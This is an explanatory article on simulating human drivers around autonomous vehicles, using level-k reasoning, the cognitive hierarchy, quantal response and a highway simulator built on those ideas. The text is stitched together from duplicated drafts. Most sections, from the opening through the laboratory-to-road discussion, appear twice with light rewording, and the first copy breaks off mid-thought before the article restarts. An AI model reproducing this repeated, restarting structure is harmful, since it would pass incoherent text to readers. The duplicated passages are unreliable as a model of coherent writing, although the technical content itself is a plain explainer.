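# Modelling human drivers around autonomous vehicles as agents with bounded reasoning

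## Why simulated traffic needs human drivers who think only a few steps ahead

Autonomous vehicles (AVs), or cars that drive themselves, already carry passengers in several American cities. They share the road there with cars that people drive, which engineers call mixed traffic. Developers test an AV's software in simulation before putting it on the road, and the simulation needs to include human drivers who merge, brake, hesitate and misjudge. One family of models treats each of these drivers as a player with bounded reasoning in a game. The modelled driver thinks only a few steps ahead about what others will do, sees the road imprecisely, and does not always pick the best available action.

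The case for modelling drivers as players in a game starts from problems with two simpler ways to fill a simulated road with cars. One is to use the simple car-following rules that traffic engineers have had for decades, and the other is to use recordings of real traffic, which anyone can download.

### Why developers test in simulation

Fatal crashes are rare, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far an AV fleet would have to drive to show that its fatality rate is no higher. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death and C is the desired confidence level, the fleet must drive ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles without a death. At 95% confidence, that is 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.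 A real fleet will have some deaths, and estimating its fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. The human rate was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

Part of this is now out of date. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. But Waymo collected those miles after putting the cars into service, and it describes the comparison as retrospective. It uses other methods to judge whether a system is ready. A developer who has just changed how the car merges cannot wait for another 275 million miles to find out whether the change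 helped. A simulator can stage the same near miss a thousand times with small variations.

### Why recordings fail

The easiest way to fill a simulated road is to replay recorded traffic. The replayed cars move exactly as the real ones did, but this is realistic only while the AV does what the car that made the recording did. If the AV brakes a second earlier than the original driver, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and can drive into it.

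Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, measured this problem in 2,636 short scenes where the AV leaves its recorded path. When the other cars simply replayed their recorded movements, at least one of them collided with the AV in 83.46% of the scenes. The researchers chose scenes that would force a conflict, so the figure doesn't estimate how often replay fails in an ordinary test. It applies to the situations worth testing, where the AV's choice affects someone else.

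*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a less selective comparison, running four driving systems through reconstructed city scenes. Under replay, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed car ran into the AV from behind. When the same cars kept to their recorded routes but could brake for obstacles, collisions that were not the AV's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. Collisions that were its fault went from 113 to 139, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the crashes that replay added were therefore ones that an attentive driver behind the AV would have avoided. Li, Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether their braking cars behave like real ones. This matters because the collision outcome changed in about half of the runs when they replaced their traffic with fewer, simpler cars, although the traffic was also thinner, so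 the change can't be attributed to the driver model alone.

Replay still has some value for training an AV, as opposed to testing it. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), systems trained with an equal mix of replayed and reacting cars had fewer collisions than systems trained with either kind alone. The researchers suspect that the replayed cars, which never give way, keep the system from learning to drive too cautiously.

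### A driver who only follows

Simulated cars that react to others need a rule for doing so. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA mostly use simple rules or replay. A standard rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000). The braking cars in *AETHER* also use it.

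In words, a driver speeds up towards a preferred speed, and brakes when the gap to the car in front falls short of the gap the driver would like. In symbols:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (d / s)²)

d = s₀ + vT + v Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the preferred speed, s the actual gap to the car in front and d the desired gap. The desired gap has one part for standing traffic (s₀), one that grows with speed (T is the time gap the driver likes to keep) and one that grows with Δv, the rate at which the driver is closing in on the car ahead. The constants a and b are the strongest acceleration and comfortable braking. Treiber and his co-authors use v₀ = 120 km/h, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.6 s, a = 0.73 m/s² and b = 1.67 m/s².

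Suppose such a driver is travelling at 90 km/h on a clear motorway when a car doing 80 km/h moves over from the slip road, 30 metres ahead. The desired gap becomes about 73 metres, and the formula gives braking of 3.9 metres per second squared, more than twice the comfortable rate. The driver did not respond to the car a moment earlier, when it was still on the slip road with its indicator on.

This is not a defect for the physicists' purpose, which was to explain traffic jams on German motorways. They reproduced the main patterns of several complicated jams by feeding in the recorded flow at the two ends of a stretch of road and varying only T. They deliberately left out lane changes. Their success is evidence about many cars following one another in a lane, but we can learn little from it about two drivers who want the same gap. Rahmani and colleagues make a related complaint, that such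 rules capture aggregate traffic but miss how much individual drivers vary and adapt. The formula doesn't represent a merging driver working out whether the other driver will slow down if they keep going, while the other driver works out the same thing.

### The merge as a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the reward each receives for every combination of actions. For a modelled driver, the reward is a single number that combines safety, speed, distance and effort. The merge can be a very small game in which two drivers reach the same gap at the same time and each either goes or yields. The numbers below are invented, but their order is what one would expect.

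| Reward to this driver | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| This driver goes | −100 | 10 |
| This driver yields | 6 | 4 |

A driver does best by going first while the other waits, and loses a little time by letting the other car in. If both drivers wait, they lose more time, and if both go, they collide.

A driver's policy gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. In this bare version of the merge, drivers observe nothing, so a policy is just the probability of going. A best response is the action that earns the most reward given what the other driver is expected to do. Here, that means yielding if the other driver goes (a reward of 6 rather than −100) and going if the other driver yields (10 rather than 4). A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to all the others, so no driver can gain by changing policy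 alone.

The merge has three equilibria. In the first, the motorway driver goes and the driver on the slip road yields. In the second, the roles are reversed. In the third, both drivers choose at random, each with the same probability of going. To find that probability, suppose the other driver goes with probability p. Going then earns 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p on average, and yielding earns 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p. These are equal when p = 6/112, or about 5.4%. If both drivers go with this probability, neither can do better by changing strategy.

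That 5.4% is also a threshold. A driver who puts the chance of the other going any higher should yield.

The equilibrium is not a very convincing prediction of human behaviour. Each driver goes 5.4% of the time, so both wait in about 90% of meetings, which is unlike a working slip road. The two lopsided equilibria are more lifelike, but the drivers can't tell from the rewards which one they are in. All three equilibria require each driver to expect exactly what the other will do, or exactly how likely it is. Game theorists call this requirement mutual consistency, and it is separate from the requirement that people choose best responses. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) drops both. Models of bounded drivers can drop either requirement or both, and it helps to know which ones a given model drops.

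### Reasoning in steps

Level-k reasoning drops mutual consistency, the assumption that drivers' beliefs about each other are correct. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule without considering anyone else's reasoning. A level-1 driver assumes all others are level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 driver does the same assuming all others are level 1, and so on.

If a level-0 driver goes, simply holding lane and speed, then a level-1 driver expects the other to go and yields. A level-2 driver expects the other to yield and goes, and a level-3 driver yields again. When a level-2 driver meets a level-1 driver, one goes and the other waits, as each expected. But two level-2 drivers both go, each sure that the other will yield, and they collide. Much of the model's appeal for AV testing is that it produces crashes from sensible reasoning based on a wrong belief, without needing a reckless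 driver.

It also shows how much the predictions depend on the behaviour assumed for level 0. If level 0 were a cautious driver who yields, level 1 would go, level 2 would yield, and every prediction would be reversed. Adding levels of reasoning does not solve this, because in this game the predictions keep alternating and never settle on an equilibrium.

In the level-k model, each player holds the strange belief that everyone else reasons exactly one step less. Camerer, Ho and Chong relaxed this assumption in 2004 with their cognitive hierarchy, in which a level-k player thinks the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of level-h players, the level-k player estimates that share as f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k − 1)) for each level h below k. The player therefore gets the relative proportions of the lower levels right but overlooks everybody at level k or above.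 The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter is the average number of steps. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines both models in one formula, with a parameter that gives level-k at one extreme and the cognitive hierarchy at the other.

The change has a drastic effect in the merge. Suppose drivers think 1.5 steps ahead on average, a value that Camerer, Ho and Chong found to fit many games. A level-2 driver now thinks there is a 40% chance that the other driver is level 0 and will go. That is far above the 5.4% threshold, so the level-2 driver yields, whereas a level-2 driver in the plain level-k model goes. A level-3 driver puts the chance at 28% and also yields, as do drivers at all higher levels. With the same mixture of people, 52% of drivers go and 28% of meetings end in a crash under plain level-k, compared with 22% and 5% under the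 cognitive hierarchy. Neither crash rate is realistic, mainly because a level-0 driver who always goes is too crude a model. But the gap between them suggests that the phrase "a level-2 driver" means little unless we specify what that driver believes.

### Where the evidence on depth comes from

The best-known evidence comes from a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists call it a beauty contest, after Keynes's description of a newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that most other readers picked. If the others choose at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning gives 15, and so on down to the only Nash equilibrium, in which everyone picks 0.

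*On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) reports that in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, people's choices clustered where one or two steps of reasoning would put them, rather than at 0. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) traces the level-k model to her attempt to explain these clusters.

A number alone is weak evidence of how somebody reached it, since a person might say 33 because it felt low enough. Other experimenters have therefore tried to identify the reasoning itself. In the mid-1990s, Stahl and Wilson had people play a series of small matrix games and sorted them by their whole pattern of choices. Their types included levels 0, 1 and 2, players who chose the Nash equilibrium strategy, and a "worldly" type who best responded to a mixture of the others. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001) hid the payoffs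 in on-screen boxes and recorded which ones people opened, because a player who never looks at the opponent's payoffs cannot be reasoning about the opponent's choice. Most subjects opened boxes and made choices as level 1 or level 2 players would.

Another method asks players to write to a teammate arguing for their choice. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives sample messages for each level. A level-1 player writes, "They will all go for a number of about 50–55", and proposes 35. A level-2 player reasons one step further, writing, "Thinking that others play 60, everybody will play 40", and chooses two thirds of 40. In these messages, at least, people sometimes reason as the theory describes.

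How many levels deep people reason depends on the game. According to *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets*, Arad and Rubinstein found 84% of their subjects at levels 0 to 3, so level 3 is not always negligible. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) stop at level 2 on the grounds that laboratory subjects very rarely reach level 3, but they had no traffic data to confirm this for drivers.

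### From the laboratory to the road

These experiments show only that most people, when they face a new game with no chance to learn, use one to three steps of reasoning about the other players and do not play the equilibrium. That is a good reason to distrust a simulator in which every driver plays a Nash equilibrium, but it does not show how many steps a driver uses on a slip road.

Most drivers have merged thousands of times. Experimenters often have subjects repeat a game because experience moves them towards equilibrium. Practice on the road might do the same, or it might replace reasoning with habit, so that drivers yield to cars on the motorway because that is what people usually do. Unlike players in the guessing game, drivers also have rules of priority, indicators, and the option of creeping forward to see what happens. They have a second or two to decide instead of several minutes,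 and they risk a crash rather than the loss of a prize.

There is a less obvious difference, and I think it causes the most trouble in practice. 

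## Why simulated traffic needs human drivers who think only a few steps ahead

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car that drives itself. AVs already carry passengers in several American cities, where they share the road with cars driven by people, which engineers call mixed traffic. Developers test an AV's software in simulation before using it on the road, and the simulation needs human drivers who merge, brake, hesitate and misjudge. One family of models treats each driver as a player with bounded reasoning in a game. The modelled driver thinks only a few steps ahead about what others will do, sees the road imprecisely, and does not always pick the best available action.

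Simulated traffic can also be built from simple car-following rules, which traffic engineers have had for decades, or from large recordings of real traffic. The case for modelling drivers as players in a game starts from the problems with both methods.

### Why developers test in simulation

Fatal crashes are rare, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far an AV fleet would have to drive to show that it does no worse. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, and C is the desired confidence, the fleet needs ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles with no deaths. For 95% confidence, that is 275 million miles, or twelve and a half years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A real fleet will have some deaths, and estimating its rate to within 20% would take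 about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. The rate for human drivers has hardly changed since 2013, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* put it at 1.10 per 100 million miles.

Part of this is now out of date. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. But Waymo collected those miles after putting the cars into service. It describes the comparison as retrospective and uses other methods to judge whether a system is ready. A developer who has just changed how the car merges cannot wait for another 275 million miles to find out whether the change helped. A simulator can stage the same near miss a thousand times with small variations.

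### Why recordings fail

The easiest way to fill a simulated road is to replay recorded traffic. The replayed cars move exactly as the real cars did, which is realistic as long as the AV does what the recording car did. But if the AV brakes a second earlier than the original driver, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and drives into it.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in 2,636 short scenes where the AV leaves its recorded path. When the other cars simply repeated their recorded movements, at least one of them collided with the AV in 83.46% of the scenes. The researchers picked scenes to force a conflict, so the figure doesn't estimate how often replay fails in an ordinary test. It applies to situations where the AV's choice affects someone else, which are the ones most worth testing.

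Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a less selective comparison in *AETHER*, running four driving systems through reconstructed city scenes. When the other cars replayed their recorded motion, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed car ran into the AV from behind. The researchers then kept the same cars on their recorded routes but let them brake for obstacles. In 656 paired runs, collisions that were not the AV's fault fell from 195 to 9, while those that were its fault went from 113 to 139, a difference that chance could explain. Replay had mostly added crashes that an attentive driver behind the AV would have avoided. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet tested whether the braking cars behave like real ones. This matters because the collision outcome changed in about half of the runs when they replaced their traffic with a few simpler cars, although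 the driver model is only part of the cause, since the swap also thinned the traffic.

Replay still has some value for training an AV, as opposed to testing it. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that training with an equal mix of replayed and reacting cars led to fewer collisions than training with either kind alone. The researchers suspect that the replayed cars, which never give way, keep the learner from becoming too cautious.

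### A driver who only follows

Popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically use simple rules or replay to control traffic, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues. A standard rule for how cars react is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing set out in 2000 in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. The braking cars in *AETHER* also use this model.

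In words, a driver speeds up towards a preferred speed, and brakes when the gap to the car in front falls short of the gap the driver would like. In symbols:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (d / s)²)

d = s₀ + vT + v Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the preferred speed, s the actual gap to the car in front, and d the desired gap. The desired gap is made up of a part for standing traffic (s₀), a part that grows with speed (T is the time gap the driver likes to keep to the car ahead), and a part that grows with Δv, the rate at which the driver is closing in. The constants a and b are the strongest acceleration and comfortable braking. Treiber and colleagues use 120 km/h for v₀, 2 m for s₀, 1.6 s for T, 0.73 m/s² for a, and 1.67 m/s² for b.

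Suppose such a driver is travelling at 90 km/h on a clear motorway when a car doing 80 km/h moves over from the slip road, 30 metres ahead. The driver's desired gap becomes about 73 metres, and the formula gives braking of 3.9 metres per second squared, more than twice the comfortable rate. A moment earlier, the car was still on the slip road with its indicator on and had no effect on the driver.

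This did not matter for the physicists' purpose, which was to explain traffic jams on German motorways. They reproduced the main patterns of several complicated jams by feeding in the recorded flow at the ends of a stretch of road and varying only T. They deliberately left out lane changes, so their success is good evidence about many cars following one another in a lane, but very little evidence about two drivers who want the same gap. Rahmani and colleagues make the related criticism that such rules capture aggregate traffic but miss how much individual drivers vary and adapt. The formula also has no term for the reasoning involved in merging, where each driver has to work out whether the other will slow down if they keep going, while the other is working out the same thing.

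### The merge as a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the reward each receives for every combination of actions. For a modelled driver, the reward is a single number that combines safety, speed, distance and effort. The merge can be modelled as a very small game in which two drivers reach the same gap at the same time and each either goes or yields. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters.

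| Reward to this driver | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| This driver goes | −100 | 10 |
| This driver yields | 6 | 4 |

When two drivers meet, the one who goes first does best, and the one who lets the other in loses a little time. Both lose more time if they wait for each other, and they collide if neither waits.

A driver's policy gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. Drivers in this simplified merge observe nothing, so a policy is just the probability of going. A best response is the action that earns the most reward given what the driver expects the others to do. Here, that means yielding if the other driver goes (a reward of 6 rather than −100) and going if the other yields (10 rather than 4). A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no driver gains by changing policy alone.

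The merge has three equilibria. In the first, the motorway driver goes and the driver on the slip road yields. In the second, they swap roles. In the third, both drivers choose at random, with the same probability of going. If the other driver goes with probability p, a driver's expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p for going and 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p for yielding. The two are equal when p = 6/112, or about 5.4%. When both drivers go with this probability, neither can do better by changing strategy.

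That 5.4% is also a threshold. A driver who thinks the other is more likely than that to go should yield. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) point out in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* that a driver can neither see nor process every car on the road, and judges distances as "close" or "far" instead of measuring them. Say the other driver has started to brake, but rain makes this hard to see, so this driver still allows a 10% chance that the other will go. Going is now worth −1 and yielding 4.2, so a perfectly rational driver yields and both cars wait.

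The symmetric equilibrium is not a very convincing prediction of human behaviour, because both drivers wait in about 90% of meetings, which does not resemble traffic on a working slip road. The two lopsided equilibria are more lifelike, but the rewards don't determine which of them the drivers are in. All three equilibria also require each driver to have correct expectations about the other. Game theorists call this mutual consistency, and it is separate from the requirement that people choose best responses. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) relaxes both requirements. A model of bounded drivers can also relax either one alone, and the choice changes the results a good deal.

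### Reasoning in steps

Level-k reasoning does not require mutual consistency, so drivers can be wrong about how others will behave. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule without considering anyone else's reasoning. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 driver does the same assuming everyone else is level 1, and so on.

Suppose a level-0 driver goes, simply holding lane and speed. A level-1 driver expects the other driver to go, and so yields. A level-2 driver expects the other to yield, and so goes. A level-3 driver expects the other to go, and so yields. When a level-2 driver meets a level-1 driver, the first goes, the second waits, and they avoid a crash. When two level-2 drivers meet, each is sure the other will yield, so both go and they collide. Much of the model's appeal for AV testers is that it produces crashes from sensible reasoning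 based on a wrong belief, without needing a reckless driver.

These predictions depend heavily on the assumed level 0 driver, though. If level 0 were a cautious driver who yields, level 1 would go, level 2 would yield, and every prediction would reverse. Adding levels does not solve this, because in this game the predicted action alternates between going and yielding with each level and never settles on an equilibrium.

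Level-k models make the strange assumption that each player believes everyone else is exactly one step behind. Camerer, Ho and Chong replaced it in 2004 with a milder one. In their cognitive hierarchy, a level-k player thinks the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of players at a lower level h, the level-k player estimates it as f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k − 1)). This player gets the relative proportions of the lower levels right but overlooks everyone at level k or above. The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter is the average number of steps. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines both models in one formula, with a parameter that gives level-k at one extreme and the cognitive hierarchy at the other.

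In the merge, the cognitive hierarchy predicts far fewer crashes than plain level-k. If drivers reason 1.5 steps ahead on average, a value that Camerer, Ho and Chong found to fit many games, a level-2 driver thinks there is a 40% chance that the other driver is level 0 and will go. That is far above the 5.4% threshold, so this driver yields, whereas a plain level-2 driver goes. Level-3 drivers put the chance at 28% and also yield, as do drivers at all higher levels. With the same mix of drivers, 22% go and 5% of meetings end in a crash under the cognitive hierarchy, compared with 52% and 28% under plain level-k. Neither crash rate is realistic, mainly because a level-0 driver who always goes is too crude an assumption. Still, the difference shows that calling a driver "level 2" means little without specifying what that driver believes about others.

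### Where the evidence on depth comes from

The best-known evidence comes from a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists call it a beauty contest, after Keynes's example of a competition won by picking the faces that most others picked. If the others choose at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22. Another step of reasoning gives 15, and further steps lead towards 0, which everyone picks in the only Nash equilibrium.

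Most people do not pick 0. Rosemarie Nagel published the first such experiment in 1995, and *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) reports that she found choices clustered where one or two steps of reasoning would put them. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) traces the level-k model to her attempt to explain the data.

A person's number is weak evidence of how they reached it, since they might say 33 because it felt low enough, so other experimenters have looked for more evidence of the reasoning. In the mid-1990s, Stahl and Wilson had people play a series of small matrix games and sorted them by their choices across all the games. The types included levels 0, 1 and 2, players who chose the Nash equilibrium, and a "worldly" type who best responded to a mixture of the others. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001)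 hid the payoffs behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones people opened, because a player who never looks at the opponent's payoffs is very unlikely to be reasoning about the opponent's choice. Most subjects opened boxes and made choices as a level 1 or level 2 player would.

In another method, players write to a teammate to argue for their choice. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives sample messages for each level. A level-1 player writes, "They will all go for a number of about 50–55", and proposes 35. A level-2 player reasons one step further, writing, "Thinking that others play 60, everybody will play 40", and chooses two thirds of 40.

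How many levels deep people reason depends on the game. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* puts 84% of Arad and Rubinstein's subjects at levels 0 to 3, so a modeller cannot assume that level 3 is negligible. Li and colleagues stop at level 2 in their highway simulator because, they say, level-3 players are very rare in experiments. They cite no traffic data to support this.

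### From the laboratory to the road

These experiments show only that most people, when they play a new game with no chance to learn, reason at most a few steps about the other players and do not play the equilibrium. That is a good reason to distrust a simulator in which every driver plays a Nash equilibrium. The experiments do not show which level of reasoning, if any, a driver uses on a slip road.

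Most drivers have merged thousands of times. In the laboratory, experimenters often repeat a game because repetition helps play converge to equilibrium. Practice on the road might do the same, or it might replace reasoning with habit, so that a driver gives way to cars on the motorway simply because that is what drivers do. Drivers also have priority rules and indicators, and they can creep forward to see what happens. They have only a second or two to decide, and they risk a crash, whereas players in an experiment risk losing a prize.

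In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the rewards and tells everybody what they are. On the road nobody does, so the modeller has to guess how much a driver minds waiting. This difference is less obvious, but it probably causes modellers more trouble. When a modelled driver yields where a real one went, the modeller may have assumed the wrong level of reasoning, or entered a 4 in the payoff table where the reward should have been a 2.

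Experience does not always bring people to equilibrium. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* reports that a cognitive hierarchy explains behaviour in the Texas electricity market, where firms bid for real money, better than Nash equilibrium does. This is encouraging evidence that the idea applies outside the laboratory, though power companies bidding in a market are very different from drivers merging from a slip road.

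### Choosing the better action, usually

The level-k driver may be wrong about the others but chooses perfectly given that belief. Quantal response gives up the perfect choice instead. People choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always:

P(action) = exp(λ × reward of that action) / sum of exp(λ × reward) over all actions

The parameter λ is the sharpness. At zero the driver tosses a coin, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response.

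If this driver is merging and the other driver yields, going is worth 10 and waiting 4, so the chance of going is 1 / (1 + exp(−6λ)). That is about 65% at a sharpness λ of 0.1 and 95% at 0.5. If the other driver goes instead, waiting is better by 106, and even at 0.1 the chance of driving into the collision is about one in 40,000. The driver often makes mistakes that lose little reward but almost never makes disastrous ones, which is more plausible than a fixed error rate. λ has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every number in the table has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value from one model can't be used in another without checking the units.

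Two such drivers can still correctly anticipate how often the other will lapse, a situation McKelvey and Palfrey called a quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, at a sharpness of 0.1, each driver in the merge goes about 19% of the time. Both go in 3.4% of meetings, twelve times as often as in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

### Three limits that look alike from outside

Bounded reasoning covers limits on depth of reasoning, quality of observation, and precision of choice. Modellers combine these limits freely, and they can be hard to tell apart from a driver's behaviour. Suppose a camera records a driver who waits although the other car has clearly slowed down. The driver may be at level 1, convinced that the other car will go. They may be reasoning flawlessly but with a 10% doubt about what the other car is doing. Or they may have seen and understood everything but still picked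 the worse action, as a driver with a sharpness of 0.1 does in 35% of cases.

An AV that signals its braking earlier and more visibly should help a driver who could not see it braking, but do little for one whose choices are imprecise. Higher stakes should reduce the imprecise driver's mistakes, while a level-1 driver, who expects a collision, keeps waiting unless waiting becomes worse than the crash. A driver's beliefs about how many steps ahead the other player thinks should depend on who that player is, so drivers might treat a recognisable AV differently from a car with a person at the wheel. To tell these three kinds of driver apart, a researcher needs many merges in which visibility, stakes or the identity of the other driver vary, because a single recorded merge has only one value of each.

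## A highway simulator filled with level-k drivers

In 2016 Li and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway with up to 30 cars, gave each car a driver who reasons at level 0, 1 or 2, and tested two AV controllers in this traffic. Both controllers drove without trouble among cars that kept to their lanes, but often came far too close to other cars when the traffic consisted of level-k drivers. The method comes from aviation, where engineers had already learned that pilots don't behave as equipment designers expect.

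### From cockpits to cars

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which detects nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its designers assumed that the pilot would wait five seconds and then carry out the manoeuvre exactly. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) cites a study of the Boston area in which pilots did so for only 13% of the warnings. For 64% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and for 23% they went the opposite way.

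Lee and Wolpert replaced the obedient pilot with a player in a game. This pilot combines the warning with a noisy observation of the other aircraft, tries to avoid both collisions and drastic manoeuvres, and expects the other pilot to reason one level lower. The pilot considers only a few randomly chosen manoeuvres and picks the one that looks best. Lee and Wolpert write, "We do not claim that humans actually think in this manner", and offer level-k as a way to predict how encounters turn out overall.

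Their model had two aircraft, while Yildiz, Agogino and Brat, in *Predicting Pilot Behavior in Medium Scale Scenarios Using Game Theory*, simulated up to 50 crossing the same airspace. Level-0 pilots held a fixed heading, and the researchers spaced them so that no two would meet. When they replaced some of these with level-1 pilots, who steer for themselves, conflicts appeared and became more common as the share of level-1 pilots grew. Conflicts increased further when each pilot could check only three points ahead instead of eight. Yildiz later worked with Li and colleagues to apply the method to highway driving.

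### What a simulated driver can do and see

Three equations move each car from one time step to the next:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + vₓ(t) Δt

vₓ(t + 1) = vₓ(t) + a(t) Δt

y(t + 1) = y(t) + v_y(t) Δt

Here x is the position along the road and y the position across it, vₓ and v_y are the speeds in those two directions, a is the acceleration and Δt is the length of a step. The driver controls a and v_y by choosing one of seven actions: keep lane and speed ("maintain"), accelerate or decelerate at 2.5 m/s², accelerate or decelerate hard at 5 m/s², or change lane to the left or the right. Speeds stay between 62 and 98 km/h. A lane change takes two seconds, during which the driver can neither brake nor turn back.

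Each driver observes five distances, the trend in each distance, and the driver's own lane. The distances are to the car ahead in the same lane and to the nearest cars ahead and behind in the lanes on either side. The driver ignores the car directly behind, because people generally trust that car not to run into them. A distance is "close" up to 21 metres, "nominal" up to 42 and "far" up to 63. The driver sees nothing beyond 63 metres, and an empty stretch of road counts as a car that is far off and moving away. Each trend is "approaching", "stable" or "moving away". The eleven observations have three possible values each, which makes 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations.

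Li and colleagues justify the coarse bins on the grounds that people judge distance only roughly. This is a reasonable argument for coarse bins, but they based the 21-metre boundary on braking, not on measurements of eyesight. It is the distance a driver needs to brake hard behind a much slower car. The largest possible difference in speed is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. If a time step lasts one second, the equations above have the driver closing 10 metres in the first second of hard braking and 5 in the next. Adding the 6 metres that the simulator allows for the length of a car gives 21 metres.

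The bins also hide differences that a real driver would notice. A car 22 metres ahead and closing at 10 metres per second is less than two seconds from contact, while one 41 metres ahead and closing at 1 metre per second is more than half a minute away. Both are "nominal" and "approaching", so if the rest of the scene is the same, the simulated driver has to respond identically to both.

In another respect, these drivers see too well. The bins make their observations coarse but add no random error, although Li and colleagues describe the bins as a reflection of the noise in human observation. Someone who judges distance with random error will sometimes mistake a car at 22 metres for a close one. The simulated driver never does, and it can always tell whether a gap of 60 metres is shrinking. Lee and Wolpert's pilots, by contrast, observed with random error. Finding out whether sharper or blurrier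 sight would make the drivers more lifelike would require comparing them with recorded traffic.

### Scoring a moment on the road

The reward for each time step is a weighted sum:

R = 10,000c + 5v + h + e

The safety term c is −1 if another car enters the driver's "safe zone", a box 6 metres long and 2 metres wide around the driver's car, and 0 otherwise. The speed term v is the driver's speed minus 80 km/h, converted to metres per second and divided by 2.5, so it runs from −2 to 2. The headway term h is −1 when the car ahead is close, 0 when it is at a nominal distance and 1 when it is far. The effort term e is 0 for "maintain", −5 for hard braking or hard acceleration, and −1 for any other action.

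Suppose a driver is doing 89 km/h and the car 30 metres ahead is doing 71 km/h, so the gap shrinks by 5 metres a second. With steps of one second, "maintain" scores 5 points, all for speed. "Decelerate" brings the driver down to 80 km/h, which scores nothing for speed and loses a point for effort, for a total of −1. Braking is therefore the worse choice on that step alone, but it becomes the better one when the next few seconds are counted too.

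| Second | Keep going: distance | Keep going: reward | Brake twice, then follow: distance | Brake twice, then follow: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 m | 5 | 25 m | −1 |
| 2 | 20 m | 4 | 22.5 m | −6 |
| 3 | 15 m | 4 | 22.5 m | −5 |
| 4 | 10 m | 4 | 22.5 m | −5 |
| 5 | 5 m | −9,996 | 22.5 m | −5 |

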